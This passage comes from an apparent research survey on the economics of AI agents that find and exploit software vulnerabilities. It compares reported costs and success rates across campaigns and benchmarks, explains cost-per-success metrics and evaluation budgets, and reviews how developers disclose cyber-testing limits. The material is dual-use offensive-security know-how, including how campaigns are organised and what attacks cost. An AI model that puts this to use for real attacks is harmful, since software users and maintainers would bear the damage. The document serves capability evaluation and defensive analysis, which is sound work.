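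Companies have publicised the results of several of the largest efforts without giving a dollar total. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits MDASH, a system that runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models, with helping to find 16 new flaws in Windows. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW combined three Chrome flaws into a working attack in six days. The $250,000 in the headline should not be read as XBOW's spending. SecureWorld's *Alert* counts 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in an early Firefox build, and more than 10,000 serious ones across the organisations with access to the model. LWN (2026) carried Mozilla's statement that such models would make all discoveries cheap, and a reader responded by asking what Anthropic would charge.

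### The figures side by side

A dash means that no figure is available.

| Reported by | System or model | Target and task | Runs or agents | Time | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xint | Best public model, first attempt | Find one V8 flaw | — | 25 hours | $350 | Not found |
| Xint | Public model, July 2026 | Find the same flaw | — | — | $43 | Found |
| Xint | Public model, September 2026 | Find the same flaw | — | 13 minutes | $4.24 | Found |
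| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Search OpenBSD | 1,000 runs | — | Under $20,000 | One serious flaw, several dozen other findings |
| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Search FFmpeg | Several hundred runs | — | About $10,000 | Several important flaws, three fixed by April |
| Carlini and colleagues | Mythos Preview | Exploit known Linux flaws | — | Half a day; under a day | Under $1,000; under $2,000 | Two exploits |
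| Ben Asher and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Search Firefox | Nearly 6,000 files | Two weeks | — | 22 vulnerabilities |
| Ben Asher and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Exploit those flaws | Several hundred runs | — | About $4,000 | Two exploits |
| Anthropic | GPT-5 | Search smart contracts | 2,849 contracts | — | $3,476 | Two flaws |
| Heelan | GPT-5.2 | Exploit QuickJS | Four agents | Just over 3 hours | About $150 | One exploit |
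| Hacktron | Opus 4.6, with human help | Exploit known Chrome flaws | 22 sessions | One week | $2,283 | One exploit |
| Exploit Intel | — | Trigger a known V8 flaw | 630 turns | 75 minutes | $14.38 | One working trigger |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM 5.3 | Exploit six Firefox versions | — | 12 to 48 hours per version | Over $100,000, of which about $1,000 per version | Six exploits |
| Ament and colleagues | GLM 5.3 | Exploit Chrome | — | — | About $100,000 | None |
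| Creative Collaboration | depthfirst's agent | Search FFmpeg | — | — | About $1,000 | 21 flaws |
| Microsoft | MDASH, several models | Search Windows | Over 100 agents | — | — | 16 flaws |
| The Hacker News | XBOW, public OpenAI model | Exploit Chrome | — | Six days | — | One exploit from three flaws |

Nearly all of these figures come from the organisations that spent the money. Outsiders have checked some of the flaws, since Mozilla, Google and FFmpeg's developers fixed many of them, but they have had no similar way to check the reported costs.

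The results column also mixes tasks of very different difficulty. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes exploitation as a ladder that runs from executing a single faulty line of code to taking full control of the target. Exploit Intel's $14.38 paid for a low rung, while the $1,000 that Ament and colleagues report paid for a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it. The starting point matters as much. Some of these agents searched a whole codebase for an unknown flaw, while others began with a published fix that pointed to the faulty code.

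Few failures are published, so the table probably overstates how well the field performs. One failure appears in a roundup by PentesterLab (2026). Eddie Zhang, a researcher, gave Strix, an autonomous hacking agent, a web application with a flaw nobody had yet published, and the agent had not found it after almost 12 hours.

### How a campaign is run

Anthropic's method is the best documented. A model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet or handles logins gets a 5. The agents start with the highest-rated files and work down the list.

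Each agent gets its own sandbox, with the program and its source code but no internet access. Its one-paragraph prompt is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability. The agent tests its guesses by running the program, then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it. Because the agents start from different files, they are less likely to report the same flaw hundreds of times.

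A tool called AddressSanitizer then checks reported memory flaws by detecting illegal memory access as it happens. Carlini and colleagues say it reliably separates real flaws from invented ones. All 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, though only 22 were vulnerabilities. A final agent reads each report and decides whether the flaw is real and important. People then check the most serious ones before Anthropic contacts the developers. Errors in a program's logic, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, cause no crash and are harder to check.

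Other organisations also divide the work by task. According to InfoQ (2026), MDASH uses separate agents to scan the code, debate whether a candidate is real, validate it, remove duplicates and try to exploit what is left. Google's Chrome team used an agent called Big Sleep in 2025, and Google dates its newer, Gemini-based system to early 2026. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Google now runs models from several developers side by side, gives them a record of Chrome's past changes and flaws, and has a separate critic agent review the work. Another automated system removes duplicates, reproduces the flaw and assigns a severity, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

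OpenAI relies more on people at this stage. In its Patch the Planet programme, engineers from Trail of Bits, the competition's runner-up, reproduce every finding and remove duplicates before a project's developers see the results. OpenAI says it does this because the models produce many false positives.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes how Heelan found a new flaw in the Linux kernel by sending code to OpenAI's o3 model through its ordinary interface, with no agent or tools. Heelan already knew that part of the kernel well from finding other flaws in it, so a human, rather than the model, chose where to look.

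### Which stage takes the budget

In a search for unknown flaws, most of the money is spent on runs that find nothing. Anthropic doesn't break down its OpenBSD spending, but it paid for a thousand search runs, and the final check applies only to reports. Checking must have cost much less than searching, unless the agents produced a great many false reports. The smart contract search found flaws even more rarely, with two in 2,849 contracts.

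When the flaw is already known, the budget goes on failed attempts to make it work. Exploit Intel's bill shows this stage by stage:

| Stage | Time | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fix and the faulty code | 9 minutes | $1.56 | 11% |
| Analyse the flaw | 3 minutes | $0.64 | 4% |
| Build the software to attack | 15 minutes | $1.80 | 13% |
| Write an input that triggers the flaw | 33 minutes | $7.57 | 53% |
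| Get around the fixes | 10 minutes | $2.37 | 16% |
| Write the report | 3 minutes | $0.27 | 2% |
| Check everything | 1 minute | $0.17 | 1% |

The agent wrote seven versions of the input, and the first six failed. Checking them accounted for 1% of the cost, because running the input shows whether it works. Failed attempts were also common in Hacktron's larger project, where Claude tried 27 unsuccessful approaches before finding one that worked. Most of the project's 2.33 billion tokens went on choosing which known flaw to use. A better scaffold might have avoided some of that token use, because in long sessions the model forgot what it had already tried and repeated failed approaches. Xint describes the same problem in agents that search large codebases, and says it designed its product to prevent it.

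Long runs cost less per token, which partly makes up for the waste. Hacktron and Heelan both paid about $1 per million tokens, probably because most of the tokens were cached input. Team Atlanta, which made many short calls, paid roughly $6 per million in the competition.

Some companies cut costs by giving routine work to cheaper models. Microsoft's MDASH uses the strongest models for difficult reasoning and cheaper ones for high-volume work. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* advertises a small model that can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, with comparable performance at half the cost of leading models. A saving of only half suggests that either the small model isn't far cheaper or the hardest tenth of the tasks accounts for much of the cost.

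### The price of the same finding over time

Of these reports, only Xint's V8 test prices the same finding at several dates. Two of Anthropic's experiments give different models the same task and show the same trend, although they count successes instead of dollars.

In the first, Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox exploit test with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on another 29. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of the second test, but if the number of attempts was similar, the cost per exploit fell unless each attempt cost about 90 times as much. SecureWorld's article says the model reportedly writes exploits 90 times faster than earlier tools. That number probably comes from dividing 181 by 2, which compares how often the models succeeded, not how fast they worked.

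In the second experiment, Anthropic gave six models 18 published fixes for Firefox flaws and three tries per fix to write an input that triggers the original flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on two of the 18, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Mythos Preview on 14. Mythos Preview produced its first 13 within 40 minutes, about half the time Opus 4.8 needed for its 11, but the last one brought the total to roughly three hours.

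Falling token prices add to the effect. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. The price in Xint's test fell much further, by 90% between July and September. If Xint's figures are typical, most of the saving came from models needing less work to find the flaw rather than from cheaper tokens.

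A lower cost for one finding doesn't mean the next target will also be cheaper. In September 2026, *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия*, a Russian news article about GLM-5.3 (Antipov, 2026), reported that an AI had put together a complex attack on Chrome for $20. The likely source is Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published the day before. A month later, Ament and colleagues reported that they had spent about $100,000 on Chrome with the same model without success. The two results are compatible if the $20 attack started from a known flaw or targeted an older or less protected version of the browser. Ament and colleagues were attacking current releases, and they think that better prompts or a stronger model might still succeed.

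## What does a cost per vulnerability count, and what does it leave out?

Published costs per vulnerability differ both in the spending they include and in what they divide it by. Suppose a system makes *n* runs for a total model bill of *C*, and *s* of the runs succeed. Together, the successes reveal *d* distinct flaws that someone has confirmed. Let *K* be everything else the work cost, such as computers, engineering and human checking. Then:

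cost per attempt = *C* / *n*

cost per success = *C* / *s*

cost per distinct confirmed vulnerability = (*C* + *K*) / *d*

At $2 a run and an 8% success rate, a success costs $25 on average ($2 / 0.08). Twenty runs cost $40 and, if they are independent, have an 81% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.92^20). They yield 1.6 successes on average, but if the target has only one flaw, every success after the first is a repeat, so the average cost per distinct flaw is about $49 ($40 / 0.81). Making one attempt at a time and stopping at the first success avoids paying for repeats, but still leaves about a 5% chance of spending $72 and finding nothing.

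*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same formula for language models in general, dividing the expected cost of an attempt by the probability of success. The result is infinite when that probability is zero. The formula applies to independent attempts at a single problem, so using an average success rate across many problems can mislead. A model that always solves eight of 100 tasks and never the other 92 also has an 8% success rate, but 20 more attempts at one of the 92 would all fail.

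### When a low success rate is still affordable

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report expected cost per success alongside the success rate. A 1% success rate looks like inability, but at $1 a run it means about $100 per success, which many attackers can afford. Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model:

| Task | Success rate | Average run | Average successful run | Cost per success |
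|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Successful runs are cheap because the model stops when it reaches the goal. Failed runs often continue to the step limit, which was 100 for the cryptography task and 1,000 for the network task.

Irregular doesn't say how many runs it made, but one success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% success rate. If that was the result, a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success would be about $190 to $38,000. Rare successes make the cost per success very uncertain, even when the evaluator knows the cost of each run precisely.

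The measure suits attackers who can try many targets, retry after a failure and expect little punishment. Irregular has in mind groups with limited resources that need only an occasional success, while defenders have to pick out the real attacks from many failed ones. The measure is much less suited to a state-backed team attacking one closely watched system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders, close off the route or cause a diplomatic incident. An agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds 8% of the time has the same cost per success, $25, as one that costs $20 a run and succeeds 80% of the time, but only the second is much use to a team that gets one try.

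If no run succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is far more informative than one abandoned after $2. That spending also gives a rough lower bound on the cost per success. After *n* failures and no successes, with *n* above about 30, the true success rate is probably below 3/*n*, so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the total spent, or about $3,300 for the $10,000 task. The bound applies only to runs of the same length with the same scaffold.

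### How the limit on each run changes the price

Cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. Let *F*(*B*) be the height of the capability curve at a limit of *B* tokens, and κ again the number of tokens a run needs to succeed. If every token costs the same, then

cost per success = price per token × average of min(κ, *B*) / *F*(*B*).

When the spending limit per run is very low, almost no runs succeed, so the cost of all the failures is divided among a few successes. Raising the limit lets more runs finish, and the cost per success falls. Eventually, most of the runs still going have made a fatal mistake or met a problem the model can't solve, so spending more on them yields very few successes and the cost per success rises. The cost per success is lowest at the limit where gaining one more success by letting runs continue would cost as much as the average success so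 far.

The invented numbers below, for 100 runs at one hard task, show both effects. They are based on the assumption that successes come, on average, halfway between one limit and the next.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | — |
| $2 | 5 | $197 | $39 | $24 |
| $5 | 15 | $467 | $31 | $27 |
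| $10 | 18 | $884 | $49 | $139 |
| $20 | 19 | $1,699 | $89 | $815 |

AISI found this shape by varying the token limit and Irregular by varying the number of turns, both on subsets of their difficult tasks. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits, because a single limit that is too low or too high overstates how much a success needs to cost.

An attacker who wants the lowest cost per success would stop each run near the lowest point of the curve. Runs stopped there don't show everything the model can do. In the invented example, the limit is $5 per run, and four of the 19 successes come only after more than that has been spent.

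### A cost-aware evaluation

Kassianik and colleagues designed their evaluation to measure how success varies with cost. They gave a range of models the same scaffold and tested them on 39 Cybench challenges for attack and 31 Boss of the SOC questions for defence. Boss of the SOC is a public exercise by the software company Splunk in which analysts trace an intrusion through security logs. Most runs had a cap of $2.10, which the agents did not know about. To find the success rate at a lower cap, the researchers rescored the finished runs, counting a success only if the run had spent less than that cap.

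This table shows some of the results on Cybench. Each total covers three attempts at every challenge.

| Model | Cap | Challenges solved | Total cost | Cost per solved challenge | Attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $42.47 | $1.16 | 7 of 117 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $48.88 | $1.45 | None |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $30.43 | $1.03 | None |
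| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $94.58 | $3.18 | 5 of 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $1.55 | $0.42 | 106 of 117 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | $1.64 | — | All 117 |

Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $0.80 to $2.10 added the equivalent of four solved challenges for $18.45, or about $4.60 each. That is more than four times the average cost per success at the lower cap, so additional successes were already getting more expensive. An evaluator who chose the cap with the lowest cost per success would have missed those four challenges. The same increase added 18.8 percentage points to Opus 4.8's success rate in an earlier run, but only 2.6 to GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 solved most challenges for less than $0.80.

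GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per solved challenge in the table, $0.42, but it solved almost none of the challenges. The figure is low mostly because the model's safeguards refused 91% of the attempts, usually before an attempt had cost much. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, the same model solved 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole change to verification, because the date and the provider's systems also differed.

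Extra money helped less in the defensive work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 93.9% of the points, and was also the cheapest, at $2.98 per thousand points. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success there depends more on choosing the right searches than on making many of them. However, the exercise is old and public, and some models scored about half the points without access to the logs, using only the question text. The cost per point therefore includes some answers that the models may have remembered.

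### What counts as a find

Counting only the successful run gives the lowest cost. On that basis, solving Irregular's cryptography task would cost $2.87 instead of $224, and finding the OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic reported would cost under $50 instead of a share of $20,000.

One tool's cost can also be correctly stated in several ways. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports three figures for LLMVD.js, which looks for flaws in JavaScript packages and writes exploits for them. The tool cost $0.089 per package on average, or $0.084 counting only packages it managed to exploit. Dividing the total cost, including packages where the tool failed, by the number of valid exploits gives $0.050 per exploit. This figure is lower because one package can yield several exploits.

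Duplicates lower the cost per vulnerability in the same way. They are the most likely explanation for DARPA's $152 per task, and they can go unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November 2026 after discovering that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings.

A crash may also come from a different flaw than the one the evaluator had in mind. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran four scaffolds on the same ten CyberGym tasks, once each. They counted how often the agent crashed the program at all, and how often its input crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one, which points to the known flaw. Dividing their totals by each count gives these costs:

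| Scaffold | Model | Total cost | Any crash | Cost per crash | Known flaw | Cost per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $8.58 | 10 of 10 | $0.86 | 8 of 10 | $1.07 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $21.06 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 |
| Cybench's agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $49.34 | 5 of 10 | $9.87 | 3 of 10 | $16.45 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | $21.43 | 8 of 10 | $2.68 | 5 of 10 | $4.29 |

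Counting any crash makes sense when the goal is to find flaws, while a comparison of models on the same problem should count only the known one. The choice changes Codex's figure by 60%, but the scaffold matters far more. With the same model, Cybench's agent cost more than 11 times as much per crash as OpenCode, so a cost per success describes the model and scaffold together. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench's agent and EnIGMA discard useful context when they shorten their history, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

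### Where the search begins

Lu and Chen told each agent which entry point to attack and gave brief guidance on the input format, but did not describe the flaw. Finding and understanding the relevant code still took 43% of all tokens across their 200 runs, some of which used tools meant to save money. Working out what was wrong and how to trigger it took another 17%. An agent that starts with a description of the flaw, as in CyberGym's main test, can skip much of this work. depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) objects that this test doesn't measure the discovery of unknown flaws, the rate of false alarms or the cost of rechecking code as it changes. depthfirst sells such a service, but the objection is sound. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that addresses part of the objection by using real systems with no planted flaws and giving no hints about where to look.

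A benchmark also leaves out the cost of searching targets that have no flaw. Anthropic's smart contract benchmark consists of 405 contracts that thieves had already exploited, and its researchers say this selection makes it impossible to work out an attacker's profit. The $1,738 per flaw in their search of new contracts includes that cost, but it depends on how they chose the contracts. They searched only 2,849 of 9.4 million contracts, selecting those that met conditions such as published source code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. The researchers expect attackers could select targets better and pay less per flaw.

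An average cost per vulnerability counts every flaw equally, although a few may account for nearly all the value. On the part of the benchmark that postdates the models' training data, agents exploited 19 contracts, two of which accounted for 92% of the money the agents could have stolen. Analysts can't price flaws in most software so directly, so they use severity ratings, which depend on who assigns them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and other models to find flaws in widely used software. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severely. The cost per serious flaw in that group is therefore nearly 1.8 times as high under the maintainers' ratings as under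 Claude's.

### Computers and engineering

In the final, AI Cyber Challenge teams spent only 22% of their total on model calls and the rest on cloud computers. Kassianik and colleagues leave out the cost of storage, human analysts' time and the computers that ran their tests. This matters little when comparing models in the same set-up, but it means their figures aren't comparable with the competition's totals.

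Few published figures include the cost of building the system. The finalists each had up to $250,000 in credit for development and spent an average of about $51,000 in the final, and neither sum includes salaries. Whether to count development depends on how often the owner will use the system. A $200,000 system adds $2,000 to the cost of each flaw if it finds 100 flaws, but only $20 if it finds 10,000. Irregular notes that a sophisticated attacker who invests in tools early may pay less per attack than an evaluation suggests, while one who can't reproduce the evaluator's scaffold may pay more.

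### The cost of checking

A widely quoted comparison sets a $315 scan against $128,000 of human work. It comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company ran a simple scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.8 million lines of its own code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model calls and returned 3,560 findings. Nobody paid the $128,000. Contrast Security assumed that an engineer who costs $72 an hour would spend half an hour on each finding:

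3,560 × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160.

Contrast Security acknowledges that many of the findings aren't worth checking. On the same assumptions, checking only the 1,000 that the scan rated high severity would cost $36,000, still more than 100 times the model bill. The company sells a rival way of finding flaws. Years of security testing had also already removed the easy flaws from the code it used, which probably raised the share of false alarms.

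A smaller test by the same company shows how badly cost per finding can rank tools. Three scanners examined 50,000 lines of code. The last column of the table below adds $36 for checking each finding.

| Scanner | Findings | Model cost | Model cost per finding | Total with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scan | 36 | $3 | $0.08 | $1,299 |
| Several specialised agents | 8 | $50 | $6.25 | $338 |
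| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $12.42 | $920 |

The simple scan costs by far the least per finding, but it becomes the most expensive once the cost of checking its results is included. It also missed the two clearest real flaws, which both of the other scanners found. On a larger codebase, better scanning might not save money overall. Contrast Security estimates that its specialised agents would need $43,000 to $107,000 in model calls to scan the 1.8 million lines, an extrapolation from a scan it stopped early.

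The company also reports that all three scanners agreed on only three of 59 distinct findings, or 5%. Its counts are slightly inconsistent, because 59 distinct findings with three in common would require a total of at least 65 across the scanners, and the table has 63. When it ran the simple scan three times, only 17% of the distinct findings appeared every time. Repeating a scan can therefore reveal new flaws, but it also gives people more findings to check.

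Models can do some of the checking for far less money than people can. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) measured the cost of agents that filter out false alarms at $0.003 to $0.19 per task, compared with Contrast Security's figure of $36 for a person. But the models' accuracy is a problem, at least for flaws that cause no crash. When Contrast Security had models from three companies vote on 523 findings, the models confirmed 14.9%, and its engineers judged that half of the findings left after the vote were false alarms.

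### From finding to fix

Project Glasswing shows how much the count shrinks between a model's first report and a fix. After nearly five months, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, counted 26,153 findings. Of these, Anthropic had reported 2,096 to maintainers without a confirmed fix, and maintainers had fixed another 202. The number of fixes is uncertain because Garrity took 202 from Anthropic's public ledger, while the company's dashboard gave 421 at the time.

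Anthropic (2026) has since published larger totals, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The same search would cost 60 times as much per fixed flaw as per candidate. Most of that gap exists because candidates are still waiting to be processed. Outside firms had not yet reviewed 83% of them, and Anthropic says human review is the rate-limiting step. In June, VulnCheck estimated that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear at the then-current pace. The cost per fixed flaw will therefore fall as maintainers catch up, even if Anthropic does no more searching.

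The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but this rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, and it sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check by the firms. Its definition of a confirmed finding also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix. Garrity cites a less favourable experience from the developer of curl, a tool for transferring data. Mythos Preview's five findings there were three false alarms, one harmless bug and one vulnerability.

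### Cheap flaws and hard ones

A falling cost per vulnerability can mean a model finds the same easy flaws with less work. Flaws it can't find at any price are left out of the average. If one model finds nine easy flaws for $9 and another finds the same nine plus a very hard one for $1,009, the first model's average is $1 per flaw and the second's is about $101, although the second is more capable.

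In Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, cost per success did not always fall as capability rose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its successful runs were much cheaper at equal token prices. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Only the success rates at each level of difficulty show this progress on hard challenges and where it stopped. Earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had been slightly stronger than GPT-5.5 overall, but *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put its cost per success at about the same or slightly higher.

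The average is also a poor guide to the cost of the next flaw in the same program. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models a search in which the easiest flaws come first and the rate of discovery falls as a power of time. If the rate falls with the square root of time, finding twice as many flaws takes four times as long, and the next flaw always costs twice the average so far. The model separates a search's starting speed from how quickly it slows down. Cheaper tokens improve only the starting speed, while a more inventive method can keep finding flaws after a faster one has slowed.

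Fuzzing shows an even steeper decline. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a rule that Böhme and colleagues derived from experiments, which says that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. UltraFuzz's own results challenge the rule, because well-coordinated fuzzers sped up by more than the number of added machines would predict. However, that speedup mainly applies to bugs already within the fuzzers' reach, and gives little reason to expect the hardest bugs to become cheap to find. Nobody has established whether searches with language models follow a similar rule, so multiplying a published cost per vulnerability by the number of flaws left in a program could badly underestimate the cost of finding them.

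## What limits do cyber evaluations set, and how far below these systems are they?

Published limits on cyber evaluation runs range from 15 steps to 100 million tokens. AISI alone uses three different limits. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as reverse engineering, in a self-contained set-up. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the limit on the easier narrow tasks is 2.5 million tokens for every model from GPT-3.5 Turbo onwards. AISI allows 50 million tokens on the harder ones.

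AISI's highest limit, 100 million tokens, applies to its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to attack in many stages. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over fully, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI made ten attempts at the full 100 million tokens with each of three recent models and five with each of several others, but stopped the two oldest models at 10 million. Its results at 100 million tokens therefore cover fewer models and fewer runs than its results at 10 million.

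In its joint study with AISI, Irregular set its limit in turns instead of tokens. It allowed 1,000 turns and, according to AISI, used a form of context compaction. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold compacts the context at 130,000 tokens, 1,000 turns come to roughly 70 million tokens. That would put Irregular's limit between AISI's two higher limits.

The next table lists these limits beside those of three public benchmarks, as *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes them. A dash means no figure is available.

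| Evaluation | Limit per attempt | Attempts per task | Agent's set-up | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, easier narrow tasks | 2.5 million tokens | 5, or 10 for older models | Simple scaffold | Correct flag |
| AISI, harder narrow tasks | 50 million tokens | 5 | Simple scaffold with compaction | Correct flag |
| AISI, The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | 5 or 10 | Simple scaffold with compaction | Share of 32 steps completed |
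| Irregular, joint study with AISI | 1,000 turns | — | Scaffold with compaction | Challenge solved |
| Cybench, original | 15 steps | — | Shell commands, short memory | Correct flag |
| ExploitGym, original | 2 hours | 1 | Each developer's own coding agent | Flag, taken through the given flaw |
| Anthropic's smart contract benchmark | 60 minutes | Up to 8 | Shell and file editor | Profit of at least 0.1 Ether or BNB |

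In AISI's high-budget runs, an agent can keep trying after a wrong answer until it succeeds or runs out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues explain that the agent learns whether it has completed the task, but gets no hint about partial progress.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, as a company network that its designers tried to make secure, with no deliberately planted route in. In that respect it is closer to a real bug hunt than the older ranges are. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, solved the range in all 12 runs.

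### How the older benchmarks started

Cybench limited agents to 15 steps to stop them from looping forever. In a second mode, which split each task into guided subtasks, agents had five steps per subtask. With the step sizes from the earlier worked example and Cybench's short memory, 15 steps use about 200,000 tokens, a twelfth of AISI's lowest limit.

Recent users of Cybench set far higher limits. Kassianik and colleagues capped most attempts at $2.10, enough for about 82 steps and 4 million tokens at the Sonnet prices in that example. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* allowed 2.5 million tokens and then 5 million.

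CyberGym's creators spent over $40,000 on model calls and used 1,000 GPU hours to test 11 models and four agent frameworks (*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*). If each model had tried all 1,507 tasks once, the model calls would have averaged about $2.40 per attempt. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its safety reports because its models' scores are too close to the maximum.

BountyBench consists of 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent runs commands and reads the results until it submits its work. In each run, the agent has only one of three tasks: finding a new flaw, exploiting a known one or patching one. Together, these tasks cover much of what the competition systems did.

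### What developers disclose

AI companies publish a safety report, usually called a system card, with each major model. Two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), show how much a reader can learn about the limits cyber evaluations set. Both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November.

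The table shows what the text of the September cards states about each test.

| Developer and test | What the model must do | Tokens | Turns | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | Not stated | 300 | Not stated | 5 in each of two modes |
| Anthropic, OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit new flaws in open-source software | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
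| Anthropic, Firefox 147 | Exploit known Firefox flaws | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| Anthropic, ExploitGym | Turn known crashes into exploits | Not stated | Not stated | 2 and 6 hours | Not stated |
| OpenAI, ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known V8 flaws | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| OpenAI, SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
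| OpenAI, ExploitGym | Turn known crashes into exploits | Capped, size not stated | Not stated | No limit | Not stated |
| OpenAI, SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without source code | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 1 and 4 |
| OpenAI, Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in its own systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, expert-supervised tests | Find and exploit new flaws in a browser and an operating system | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 41 hours used | Not stated |

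Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a token count for any limit. On ExploitGym, Anthropic limits hours and OpenAI limits tokens, so their results have no common scale. OpenAI does plot its ExploitGym results against output tokens, which is more useful than a single score.

An unreported budget matters most when the score is low. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox attempts, so a bigger budget could have raised the result only slightly. On OSS-Fuzz, the model reached the top grade on 17 targets out of roughly 830 starting points. Without knowing the budget, a reader can't tell whether the rest were too hard or the runs were too short.

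The number of attempts can change a result just as much. On ExploitBench, Anthropic counts individual runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1 achieved a full exploit in 222 of 410, or 54%. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, and reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeded 54% of the time on every flaw would score about 98% under OpenAI's rule (1 − 0.46^5). Real flaws vary in difficulty, so this doesn't show that the two models are equal, but the gap between 54% and 100% is weak evidence of which is better. OpenAI also suspects that GPT-6 Astra memorized some of the flaws from its training data.

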